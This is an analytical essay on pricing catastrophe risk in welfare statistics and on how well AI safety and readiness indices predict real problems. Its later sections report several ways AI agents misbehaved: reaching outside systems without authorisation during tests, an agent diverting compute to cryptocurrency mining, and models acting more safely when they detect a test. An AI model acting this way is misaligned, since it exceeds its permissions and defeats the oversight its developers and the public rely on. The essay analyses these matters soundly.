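The Council's report did have some effect. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The White House Prepared for a Pandemic*, people who had helped write the report claim that it prompted immediate presidential action and so sped up development of a COVID-19 vaccine. They had an interest in saying so, but the president did issue an executive order on influenza vaccines, and the ten-year strategy that followed, published by the American health agency ASPR, cites the report. The report appeared only about three months before the first cases in Wuhan, too late for any new factory to be ready.

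Uncertainty about the probability of a pandemic does not justify spending so little. Glennerster and colleagues propose a worldwide programme to build vaccine production capacity in advance, costing $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year afterwards. At their 4% discount rate, this equals about $7.4 billion a year. If the probability of a pandemic were half the estimate, the expected annual loss would still be $356 billion, and the programme would pay for itself if it prevented about 2% of that loss.

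Incentives are a better explanation. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that the capacity to produce one course in early 2021 was worth $5,800 to society. Companies therefore had far too little reason to build spare factories. Governments can also hope that other countries will pay for the factories, although Glennerster and colleagues calculate that the United States would gain $61 billion from its own programme even if no other country took part.

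## Entering catastrophe risk in a welfare statistic

A government that neglects pandemic risk faces few consequences until a pandemic arrives, partly because the figures that voters and officials watch do not get worse as the danger grows. One remedy would be to include the risk in those figures.

### What the figures showed before and after 2020

In 2019, no standard welfare statistic reflected the risk of a pandemic. GDP is the value of what an economy produces in a year, and life expectancy depends on that year's death rates. The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index combines life expectancy, years of schooling and income per head. None of them has a term for events that might happen, so two countries with the same output, death rates and schooling would have had the same values even if one had a 3% chance of a severe pandemic every year and the other had none.

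| Statistic | Before the pandemic | Worst pandemic year | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP, billions of 2012 dollars | 19,075 (2019) | 18,678 (2020) | 22,047 (2025) |
| US life expectancy, years | Just under 79 (2014) | Just under 76.5 (2021) | 79.0 (2024) |
| US HDI | 0.928 (2015) | 0.921 (2021) | 0.938 (2023) |
| World HDI | 0.731 (2015) | 0.742 (2020 and 2021) | 0.756 (2023) |

American output passed its 2019 level within a year. *Counting What Counts* (2026), from the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, reports that world output shrank only twice between 1980 and 2025, in 2009 and 2020.

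The earlier life expectancy figures come from CBS News' *Life expectancy in U.S. hit record high of 79 years in 2024*. The 2024 U.S. figure is the highest on record, according to CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026). Schumacher, Kyu and colleagues found that global life expectancy fell by 1.6 years between 2019 and 2021.

The HDI moved much less. In the figures from UNDP (2025), the American value fell by less than 1% between 2015 and 2021, and the world value merely stopped rising for a year. UNDP's *Breaking the gridlock* called the world's losses in 2020 and 2021 steep but reported that the index had since risen above its 2019 value. Growth has been slow since then. The rise projected in 2025 was the smallest since 1990, excluding 2020 and 2021, according to IISD's *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development*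 (2025).

### Why life expectancy and GDP mislead in opposite directions

Life expectancy is normally calculated from a period life table. Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*, explain that such a table follows an imaginary group of people who experience one year's death rates throughout their lives. The figure for 2021 therefore shows how long people would live on average if death rates stayed at their 2021 levels, so it exaggerates the lasting loss from a pandemic that ends.

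As a rough calculation, if each of the nearly 1.5 million Americans in the Heritage commission's count of excess deaths lost 12.5 years, the remaining life expectancy of a 75-year-old in 2024, the average loss across 340 million people would be about 20 days. Life expectancy fell by about two and a half years, more than 40 times as much.

Life expectancy has the opposite fault after death rates return to normal, because the people who died no longer affect it. Causes other than COVID-19 also contributed a lot to the record life expectancy in 2024. Arias and colleagues attribute 45.3% of that year's improvements to fewer deaths from unintentional injuries, which include most drug overdoses, and only 10.8% to fewer COVID-19 deaths. Andrew Stokes, who studies population health at Boston University, told Scientific American he was concerned that the recovery obscured a slowdown that began in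 the decade before the pandemic.

GDP counts a death only as lost output, and most people who died of COVID-19 were past working age. Deaths can even raise GDP per head. If 1,000 people produce $60 million a year and ten pensioners die, output per head rises from $60,000 to about $60,600. Lost output is only about 6% of the recalculated American total, so GDP alone misses nearly all of the loss.

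The HDI includes income and life expectancy, so it has the problems of both. It also misses most of the harm from closed schools, because it counts years of schooling rather than what pupils learn.

### Recording a loss only when it happens

The simplest design records disasters as they occur and uses no forecasts. Existing statistics do this incompletely. A statistical office could improve on them by subtracting the value of excess deaths from each year's income. At $7 million per death, the US deduction would have averaged about 15% of GDP from 2020 to 2022.

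But the risk of a pandemic would not have lowered such a figure in 2019. The figure doesn't rise when a government reduces a risk or fall when a risk grows, and when a catastrophe happens, it makes the government then in office look responsible for decades of neglect. It would never include the loss from a catastrophe that kills everyone, because no one would be left to calculate it.

### Subtracting the expected loss every year

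Alternatively, the statistic could treat a risk like an insurance premium and subtract the expected annual loss from income:

adjusted income = income × (1 − p × L)

Here p is the yearly probability of the disaster and L is its cost as a share of a year's GDP. Cutler and Summers put the cost of COVID-19 at about 90% of a year's GDP. With a 1% yearly probability, the deduction is 0.01 × 90% = 0.9% of GDP, and with a 3% probability it is 2.7%. For a country with a GDP of $85,000 per head, that is $765 or $2,295 per person. The recalculated cost, about 73% of 2020 GDP, lowers the deductions to 0.7% and 2.2%.

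One pandemic in 50 years is almost as likely if the annual risk is 1% as if it is 3%, so the record of the past 50 years can't show which deduction is right. The two deductions differ by 1.8% of income, while American GDP grew by 2.6% a year before the pandemic. If forecasters raised their estimate from 1% to 3%, the revision would cancel most of an ordinary year's growth, even though neither the economy nor the risk had changed.

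If the estimate never changes, the deduction lowers income by 0.9% every year but leaves the growth rate, which is what most people look at, unchanged. Any new information in the adjusted series would come mainly from revisions to the probability, which is the least reliable part of the calculation.

Rewarding preparedness would also be hard. Suppose a country's new laboratories and vaccine factories would reduce the loss from a pandemic by a tenth. Its deduction would fall from 0.9% to 0.81%, but raising the estimated probability from 1% to 1.1% would cancel nearly all of that improvement. Statisticians would also need to know how much the laboratories and factories reduce the loss, and the studies of the GHS Index have not settled whether measured preparedness reduces deaths at all.

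Deductions of 0.9% a year also create an accounting problem. Over a century, they add up to 90% of a year's GDP, the cost of the one pandemic expected in that time. If the statistic also recorded the deaths and lost output when the pandemic came, it would count the same loss twice. A statistical office could avoid this by adding to each year's deduction only the difference between the actual and the expected loss, but in a year without a pandemic this would cancel the deduction, and the statistic would again record losses only when they happen.

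Subtracting an expected loss treats a 1% chance of losing 90% of a year's income as no worse than losing 0.9% for certain. Most people would pay more than 0.9% of their income to avoid that chance, so the deduction is probably too small even if the probability is right.

### Publishing the risk separately

A third possibility is to leave the income figure unchanged and publish a measure of risk next to it. The producers can then give a range for the risk instead of a single number, and errors in the risk measure do not affect the income figure. UNDP seems to be moving in this direction for climate. A preview of its 2026 Human Development Report presents a hazards index built from six indicators of exposure, with maps ranging from the whole world to small areas.

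However, people can ignore a separate risk figure, and it gives them no way to weigh the risk against income. If income rises by 2% and the risk index worsens by five points, the two numbers don't show whether the country is better off. The 2019 GHS Index was a separate figure of this kind, and its best-known use by a head of government was to reassure people.

One compromise is to publish an adjusted figure alongside the original. UNDP does this with two adjusted versions of the HDI. One lowers the score for inequality, and UNDP puts the worldwide reduction at 22.0%. The other lowers it for pressure on the planet, and is the closer precedent for catastrophe risk because much of the harm from that pressure lies in the future.

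The planetary adjustment multiplies a country's HDI by the average of two indices, one for carbon dioxide emissions per person and one for the raw materials the country uses. For Panama, UNDP's *Planetary pressures–adjusted Human Development Index* (2025) puts these indices at 0.959 and 0.573. Their average is 0.766, so Panama's HDI of 0.839 becomes 0.643, and the country drops 43 places. Georgia has almost the same HDI but uses far fewer materials. Its HDI falls only to 0.772, and the country rises 32 places.

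Nobody has shown that the two indices deserve equal weight, and Panama's result depends a great deal on the weights chosen. But both indices use things that statisticians can measure today, and two offices with the same data would get the same answer. A deduction for pandemic or AI risk would require a probability estimate, and two competent offices' estimates could easily differ by a factor of three or more.

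### What the UN expert group proposed

The main international effort to supplement GDP has so far avoided such probabilities. The UN Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP in May 2025, at the request of member states. The group published an interim report that November, as Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari recount, and its final report in May 2026.

The final report proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators, none of which estimates the probability of a future catastrophe. The closest is greenhouse gas emissions, which can be measured now and make later harm more likely. There is no obvious equivalent for pandemics or AI.

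One part of the dashboard is called "sustainability and resilience", and resilience includes the capacity to absorb shocks. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP calls resilience "notoriously difficult to measure" and assesses it by the resources a society can draw on. The indicators include the stock of buildings and equipment, the share of young people not in work, education or training, and years of life lost to early death. Two others, trust in other people and confidence in the civil service, are relevant to pandemics, since Bollyky and colleagues linked trust in other people and in government to fewer infections. The dashboard does not include laboratories or emergency plans. The group deliberately limited it to outcomes and left out what it calls enablers, such as research and state capacity.

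Many participants in the group's consultations advised against indicators that are politically sensitive or whose methods are disputed, and an official probability of catastrophe would have both problems. They also feared that too much complexity would lead people to go back to using GDP.

The experts wanted a few headline figures as well as the dashboard, but could not agree on any. One of the two options they describe starts with household income and reduces it when a country does badly on inequality, health or the environment. More dimensions could be added later, so a deduction for catastrophe risk would fit. The experts did not suggest one, but they say that for most dimensions nobody has yet estimated how much income people would give up for an improvement.

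They cite AI mainly as a reason to keep the framework under review. They think judging AI only by its contribution to GDP would be short-sighted, because AI could speed up productivity growth but also bring mass unemployment and new weapons. They recommend that countries set up national dashboards by 2027, with annual UN reporting on all countries from then on. According to the United Nations, governments discussed the report and the scope of further negotiations in June 2026.

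### The same subtraction for AI

Some researchers fear that advanced AI could kill everyone, either because people misuse it or because a system more capable than humans escapes their control. Given a probability of extinction, the expected annual loss is easy to calculate. The United States has about 340 million people. If each life is valued at $7 million, the total is $2,380 trillion, so a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction is an expected loss of about $2.4 trillion a year.

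| Yearly probability of extinction | Expected annual loss | Per person | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $24 billion | $70 | 0.08% |
| 0.01% | $240 billion | $700 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | $2.4 trillion | $7,000 | 8% |
| 1% | $24 trillion | $70,000 | 82% |

The deduction is proportional to the probability. If the probability is above about 1.2% a year, the deduction exceeds GDP and adjusted income becomes negative.

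Expert estimates of existential risk from AI span most of the range in the table. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). The median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the means were above 10%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, uses 1% to represent the low end of expert opinion. These probabilities cover the whole future or a long stretch of it, so a yearly figure also depends on when the danger comes. A 1% risk spread over a century is about 0.01% a year, while a 10% risk within a decade is about 1% a year. The deduction would be 0.8% of GDP in the first case and more than 80% in the second.

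The plausible deductions for pandemics in the earlier example, by contrast, differed by a factor of three. Pandemics have happened before, and even a short record rules out extreme claims. There is no record of AI catastrophes on this scale, and survival so far is weak evidence about the risk from systems that do not exist yet.

Even the meaning of the probability is in dispute. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes work like Jones's for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence, a vastly capable system with goals its makers did not intend, would harm people. If such a system often had reasons to leave people alive or even help them, the chance of extinction would be lower than the chance of losing control.

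A deduction for AI's dangers would also be one-sided unless the statistic credited AI's expected benefits. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) calculates what one-time chance of killing everyone people should accept in return for much faster growth. The acceptable risk is 33% if extra consumption loses its value slowly as people get richer, but 2% or less if it loses its value faster, because rich people then gain little from becoming richer and have a lot to lose by dying. If AI also halved death rates, the acceptable risk would be about 25% even in the second case. An office that wanted to adjust income for AI would therefore need to forecast its medical benefits as well as its dangers.

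### Whether the value of a life carries over

The other input, $7 million per person, comes from choices about small risks, and Hammitt's example showed that people with limited money would pay less per unit of risk to avoid larger ones. A yearly extinction risk of 0.1% is small enough for the $7 million value to be nearly right for that year. At 1% a year, the deduction in the table should be roughly half as large.

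Extinction also differs from the deaths that workers risk on the job. A worker who accepts a dangerous job expects family, friends and country to survive. Extinction would remove them all, along with everyone who might have been born later, so wage data can't show what people would pay to prevent it. Many would presumably pay more than they would for their own safety alone. People's limited budgets lower the value and the loss of everyone else raises it, and no one knows which effect is larger.

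The dispute over age matters less for extinction than it did for COVID-19. Extinction would kill people of all ages, so the victims' average age would be close to that of the workers whose wages are used to make the estimates.

### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

Jones asks how much a country should spend to reduce the risk from AI, which is a more practical question than how much to subtract from income. He starts with COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts believe the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so comparable spending might be worthwhile.

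The 4% agrees well with the official data, since American output in 2020 was 4.2% below the pre-pandemic forecast. But some of that output was lost to illness and disruption that protected nobody, so not all of the 4% was given up for safety. The 0.3% also describes a country that took precautions, and more people would have died without them. Jones acknowledges that the analogy has many limitations, that the pandemic was short, and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. The comparison shows that a rich country can tolerate a loss of that size, but it does not show how much the country should spend on a different danger.

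His rough calculation uses a value of $10 million per life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year if the spending removed the whole risk.

The full model drops that condition. A typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which comes at the end of a period of several years. The baseline assumptions are:

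- The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything to reduce it.
- Spending can remove at most half of it.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.
- The danger comes after ten years.
- Future generations count for nothing.

With these assumptions, Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Because the inputs are so uncertain, he also ran 10 million simulations with different values, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in about 33%, mostly where the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it.

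The baseline figures in this March 2025 draft are inconsistent. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but lowering the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The inconsistency seems to come from mismatched units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption, then compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one year. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with all ten years of cost.

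| Assumptions | Best spending in the draft, % of GDP a year | With ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8 | 0 |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3 | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2 | 0 |
| 1% risk, one future generation counted | 29.5 | About 5 |
| 5% risk | Not given | 8.3 |
| 10% risk | Not given | 15.8 |

With the full cost included, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above roughly 2.4% or if future generations count. The case for spending a large share of GDP then depends on accepting an estimate like the survey's medians of 5% or 10%. Jones's more modest conclusion, repeated in the abstract of his published chapter, is that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. That also becomes doubtful for a selfish population facing a 1% risk.

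Still, a result of zero is a weak argument for spending nothing, because the model assumes that the first billion dollars reduces the risk hardly more effectively than the next, and that even a year's GDP would remove only a quarter of it. If some safety research or testing is cheap and effective, it would be worth buying at much lower levels of risk.

Growiec and Prettner reach a larger figure, finding that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even a 1% risk. But they compare a risky future with one in which the payments guarantee safety and enormous wealth, and in their baseline scenario AI raises economic growth to 30% a year. Their figure is the value of complete safety in such a world, and it does not show that any available programme could provide it.

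### An uncertain deduction or an implicit zero

The argument for a deduction is that leaving a risk out of a welfare statistic has the same effect as setting it to zero, which is almost certainly wrong. In 2019, a deduction of 0.9% for pandemics would have been a better guide than none, even if the right figure was 0.5% or 2.7%. Statisticians already estimate things they can't observe, such as the rent homeowners would pay for their own homes. To publish a deduction, its producers would also have to state a probability and a value for life, which others could then criticise.

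The argument against including catastrophe risk is that people trust official statistics because different statisticians would get about the same result from the same data. The deduction for rent may be somewhat off, but statisticians can check it against actual rents, and they have nothing similar for a yearly probability of extinction. A government could raise measured welfare by appointing more optimistic forecasters, and its opponents would reasonably suspect it of doing so. People might then trust even the sound parts of the statistic less.

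The argument about zero is strong for pandemics but weak for AI. A pandemic deduction of about 0.5% to 3% of income is uncertain but informative, and a statistical office could publish it as a companion series, as UNDP does with its adjusted versions of the HDI. For AI, the estimate could be anywhere from under 1% of GDP to more than 80%, depending mostly on which expert the office asked, so publishing a single figure would overstate what is known.

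Governments also do not need the total to decide what to buy. At $7 million per life, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth about $2.4 billion to the United States, whether the overall chance is 0.1% or 10%. A programme that achieves at least that reduction and costs less than $2.4 billion is worthwhile. Officials would still have to judge whether a particular programme achieves it, but they would not have to estimate the overall chance of extinction.

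## Judging AI safety and readiness indices by the same tests

A government deciding what to spend on AI safety needs to know which developers have safeguards that work and how well its own country could cope if those safeguards failed. Several organisations publish scores on these subjects. Like the GHS Index in October 2019, these scores measure readiness before a disaster, and they share some of the weaknesses that COVID-19 exposed in that index.

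### What the indices score

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI developers on how responsibly they build and release their systems. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, particularly AI. The July 2026 edition, its fourth, has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The evidence is public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered.

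Seven experts on AI research and governance review this evidence and give letter grades, though not every expert grades every domain. The institute converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them. The six domains count equally, but within a domain each expert decides how much each indicator matters. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores with other weights, which users of the GHS Index could do with its spreadsheet.

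Anthropic came first with 2.66 (a C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (both C). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Small differences in score mean as little here as they did in the GHS Index. A drop of only 0.03 from the previous edition lowered OpenAI's grade on the scorecard from C+ to C. OpenAI's grade still appears as C+ in one place in the report's text.

The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index scores 174 economies, using data for 2023. Each score is a simple average of four parts (digital infrastructure, human capital, technological innovation and legal frameworks), which the IMF chose because they are likely to help a country adopt AI smoothly. The data come from bodies such as the World Bank and the International Labour Organization. IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India* lists Singapore (0.80), Denmark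 (0.78) and the United States (0.77) among the leading economies, with China at 0.63 and India at 0.49.

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which covers 195 countries. According to a summary by Credit Libanais, a Lebanese bank, the 2025 edition measures how far a government can use AI to benefit the public. Its 69 indicators fall under six headings: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience.

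Neither index mainly measures danger. A country can score well because it has fast networks and skilled workers, so a high score doesn't show that it is ready for an AI disaster, though the indices' names could suggest this. Such a country may even be more exposed, since one that relies on AI in its hospitals and power grid has more to lose when the AI fails.

The closest AI equivalent of the GHS Index is the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which scores 40 countries. Its six pillars cover the governance environment, national institutions, governance instruments, research, international participation and preparation for existential risks. ABBL, Luxembourg's banking association, names the publishers as the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and a research centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The index found that developed countries were generally better prepared, but preparation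 for existential risks was poor almost everywhere. In 2019, the GHS Index reported much the same about preparation for epidemics.

*The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026), from GCSCC, a cybersecurity research centre at Oxford, is a narrower tool that resembles the self-assessments countries send to the WHO. It lets a country evaluate its own readiness for AI's security risks. It is meant to guide decisions within a country, so it avoids some of the problems of a public ranking.

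| Index | What it mostly measures | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Developers' safeguards, and some of the harm from their products | Higher-graded developers have as many serious incidents as others with similar models and as many users |
| AI Preparedness Index | Readiness to adopt AI | Higher-scoring countries adopt AI no faster than others with similar incomes |
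| Government AI Readiness Index | Governments' ability to use and manage AI | Higher-scoring governments get no better results from AI |
| Global Index for AI Safety | National safeguards | Higher-scoring countries handle AI incidents no better |

None of the four indices measures exposure, meaning how much a country depends on AI and what would happen if AI failed or someone misused it.

The results in the last column are inferences from each index's subject, and a useful index would include its own. Those for the IMF's AI Preparedness Index would be the easiest to check, because surveys already record how many firms use AI. But that test would have to allow for countries' wealth, as the tests of the GHS Index did. The World Bank reports that high-income countries dominate the top of the IMF's index, though some countries score higher than expected from their economic structure.

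The rankings also disagree with one another. *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), a technical note from the Inter-American Development Bank, found average correlations of only 0.33 to 0.47 among the major AI readiness and governance rankings. This means a country's position on one ranking accounts for about 11% to 22% of the variation in another. By comparison, the GHS Index and the Joint External Evaluation had a rank correlation of 0.82. Some disagreement is natural when one index measures adoption and another regulation, but whether a country appears "ready for AI" depends heavily on which index its ministers consult.

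### Documents and performance

The GHS Index gave Britain 91.9 for rapid response, although Britain's only pandemic strategy was for a disease other than COVID-19. The Government AI Readiness Index may have a similar problem. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reports that Britain, Egypt, Serbia and Australia all scored a perfect 100 for policy capacity in 2025, yet Egypt's overall score was 57.5. Policy capacity is meant to cover both designing policies and carrying them out. All four governments seem unlikely to be perfect at both, so the score probably depends more on whether a government has certain policies than on how well they work.

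The AI Safety Index relies on documents too, especially in its safety frameworks domain, which grades companies' published plans for managing severe risks. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Companies also rarely publish information about how well they protect their models from theft, so the institute can't assess this.

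But the index includes some evidence of performance, which the GHS Index almost entirely lacked. One indicator uses HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark that tests, among other things, whether models refuse harmful requests and avoid social bias. Alibaba's model had the highest average, 0.98 out of 1, just ahead of OpenAI's (0.97) and Anthropic's (0.96), and Mistral's had the lowest (0.67). Google's average of 0.87 evidently leaves out its score of 0.00 on the social bias test, which would lower the average to 0.70.

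Alibaba's cloud division still received a D- overall. This can be consistent with its benchmark results, because a model that refuses harmful requests may come from a company with no published plan for more dangerous models. One reviewer described passing such benchmarks as "basic functionality", and the institute treats the results as a minimum.

Outside testing would be better evidence of how safeguards perform under stress, but its independence is limited. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, although some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. Assessors need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before a model's release. OpenAI also told the institute that outside tests finished only after the model was in broad use within the company. Tests that finish then can still protect the public, but they are too late to protect against what the model might do inside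 the company.

### Leadership, trust and the top rank

Trust and the quality of government were the part of the GHS Index most consistently associated with lower mortality, but they made up only 12.8% of the score. The AI Safety Index gives a sixth of its score to governance and accountability, which covers a company's legal structure, its whistleblowing policy and whether employees can safely report a danger in practice.

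The last of these matters because a policy can look good on paper. The reviewers thought the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, and even they score at or near zero on matters such as standards for investigating complaints.

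The index also records whether leaders keep their promises. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their systems approached certain danger levels. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, says in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems even when this is demonstrably unsafe. The index therefore gives readers some warning that a company may abandon its written plan under competitive pressure. None of the six headings of the Government AI Readiness Index or the four parts of the IMF's index is specifically about public trust.

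Producers of country rankings can expect governments to advertise good results. According to The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia’s Leader in AI Readiness*, Kazakhstan's AI ministry publicised the country's rise from 76th to 60th place in the Government AI Readiness Index. Egypt rose from 65th to 51st with a gain of only 1.9 points, and Oxford Insights had changed its method between the two editions. Publicising a rank does little harm if everyone understands that the ranking is about using AI. Citing it as evidence that a government could handle an AI emergency, as Trump cited the GHS Index in February 2020, would do more harm.

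The AI Safety Index is harder to misuse in this way because it grades companies against an absolute standard rather than against the best performer. The top-ranked company has a C+, so its rank is difficult to present as total preparedness.

Absolute grades have their own weakness, because the experts' standards may shift. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), published in December, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a B for risk assessment, but seven months later both had a C+. Their practices may have become worse, or less adequate for more capable models, but the panel also gained a member and may have become stricter.

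### The incidents of 2026 as a small trial

In 2026, AI models or agents (which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached outside systems without authorisation during tests. These cases are a small test of the AI Safety Index, since preventing such access is part of developing AI safely.

The December 2025 grades are the natural ones to use, because some of the events had already happened when the experts awarded the July 2026 grades. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its cases went back to April. The July edition collected evidence only until 3 June, and its record of incidents includes none of these cases.

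| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Unauthorised access during tests in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | None known |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | None known |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | None known |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | None known |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | None known |

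The developers with known cases averaged 2.04 in December, and the other four averaged 1.07. At first glance, this looks as embarrassing as the early comparisons of GHS Index scores with COVID-19 deaths.

The trial is too small to settle much. Of the 70 ways to choose four developers out of eight, four give an average rank at least as high as that of the developers with known cases. If grades and incidents were unrelated, a result at least this unfavourable to the index would therefore occur about 6% of the time. A trial of this size could pass the usual two-sided test of significance only if the four developers with known cases had the four highest or the four lowest grades.

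Counting Alibaba as a fifth case would also change the result, from 6% to 29%. The Future of Life Institute reports that during training, an Alibaba agent connected to an outside address and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. Whether to count this case is debatable, because it happened in training rather than in a test, and because Alibaba's researchers had described it in a 2025 paper, so it did not clearly come after the December grades.

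A fair comparison would also need models of similar ability. A model can break into an outside system only if it is good enough at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and the leading developers' models acquired that skill first, much as the coronavirus reached many high-scoring countries early.

The amount of testing also matters, because a company that never runs such tests can't have an incident during one. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, and the institute found no public mention of any at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. Companies also differ in how closely they watch their tests and how much they disclose. The invented figures below show how far these differences can distort the comparison.

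| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 10,000 | 500 |
| Share of runs with unauthorised access | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Actual cases | 10 | 2 |
| Share noticed and disclosed | 90% | 50% |
| Disclosed cases | 9 | 1 |

Developer B's models are four times as likely to reach an outside system in any one test, but Developer A discloses nine times as many cases, so A looks worse when disclosed cases are counted. Countries that counted more of their COVID-19 deaths looked worse for the same reason. Excess mortality can be used to estimate the deaths that countries missed, but there is no equivalent for AI incidents that nobody noticed.

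The index's grades for particular domains did better than its overall ranking. In December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a D for existential safety, the domain that covers monitoring and control of models used inside the company. The other five developers got an F. These grades were a warning that controls were weak at all eight companies, including those with the best overall scores. The GHS Index's finding that no country was fully prepared had been right in much the same way.

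The warning was still not very specific, since none of the 37 indicators in the July edition deals directly with keeping test environments separate from outside systems. A company could have used the index as a checklist and overlooked this gap, as Britain overlooked its lack of a test-and-trace system that could expand quickly.

Another event of 2026 counts in the index's favour. In December 2025, xAI was the only developer with an F for current harms. In January, users of its Grok chatbot produced sexualised images of real people. The institute cites an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 depicting children. The December grades for current harms would have been a good guide to which company's products were most likely to cause widespread harm. This is only one case, but the harm came from a product in public use, so finding it depended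 less on how carefully the company looked for problems.

Comparisons of everyday harm also fail to adjust for how many people use each product. OpenAI and Google face lawsuits over users' suicides, while the entries for DeepSeek and Mistral cover data leaks and hacking. ChatGPT has vastly more users than Mistral's chatbot, so we would expect it to be involved in more harm even if both were equally safe. Some entries also depend on facts still in dispute. For example, the institute lists reports that the American military may have used Anthropic's model to help choose targets for a strike that hit an Iranian school. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that its model was used.

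### Where AI differs from a pandemic

The producers of an AI index have no series of past AI catastrophes they could use to set their weights, or to check whether a C+ means a yearly risk of one in a thousand or one in ten. The GHS Index's weights also came from expert judgement, but researchers could later compare its category scores with COVID-19 deaths.

AI also changes much faster than public health systems. The July 2026 edition assessed outside testing for models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By the time the edition appeared, Anthropic had released a newer model and OpenAI had announced one. National laboratories had changed little by early 2020 from those the GHS Index scored the year before. An AI developer's safeguards, however, may be adequate for the model the experts graded but inadequate for its successor.

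Unlike a virus, an AI system can behave differently because it is being measured. A model that can detect a test may act more safely during it than afterwards. An outside group that tested Meta's model checked for signs of this ability, known as evaluation awareness.

Some islands kept COVID-19 out for long periods, but a country can't rely on distance or closed borders if a developer elsewhere loses control of a system that operates over the internet. National preparedness would still help with smaller emergencies, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. In the most extreme cases, every country's safety might depend on decisions made at one company.

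An average grade is then a poor guide to the overall risk. If nine developers' risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₉),

where p₁ to p₉ are their separate yearly probabilities. Suppose eight developers each have a risk of 0.1% and the ninth has a risk of 2%. The total is about 2.8%. Halving the risk at all eight of the safer companies lowers it to 2.4%, while halving the risk at the ninth lowers it to 1.8%. An index would serve governments better if it drew attention to the most dangerous developer, which could be one with a low grade or one with a fairly good grade and a much more capable model.

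This also makes country rankings hard to interpret. The *Global Index for AI Safety* covers 40 countries, but only a few of them host developers of the most capable systems. A weak regulator in one of those few could endanger everyone, while one elsewhere may mainly affect its own population.

Nobody would be left to check an index's scores after human extinction, so the fact that extinction hasn't happened is not evidence for or against the index. Any test has to use smaller events, and it is uncertain whether the companies best at preventing small incidents are also best at preventing the largest ones.

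### Drills, incident reports and smaller events

*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* proposes borrowing from systems for pandemics and disasters, including early warning, standard incident reports and agreed emergency procedures. One of its models is the humanitarian cluster system, which countries and aid agencies developed after the poor international response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. The system names a lead agency in advance for each task, such as shelter, health or telecommunications. An equivalent for AI would settle, before an emergency starts, who has the authority to act. COVID-19 is a reason to be careful with such proposals. Many countries had pandemic procedures and did not follow them, so governments would also need to practise.

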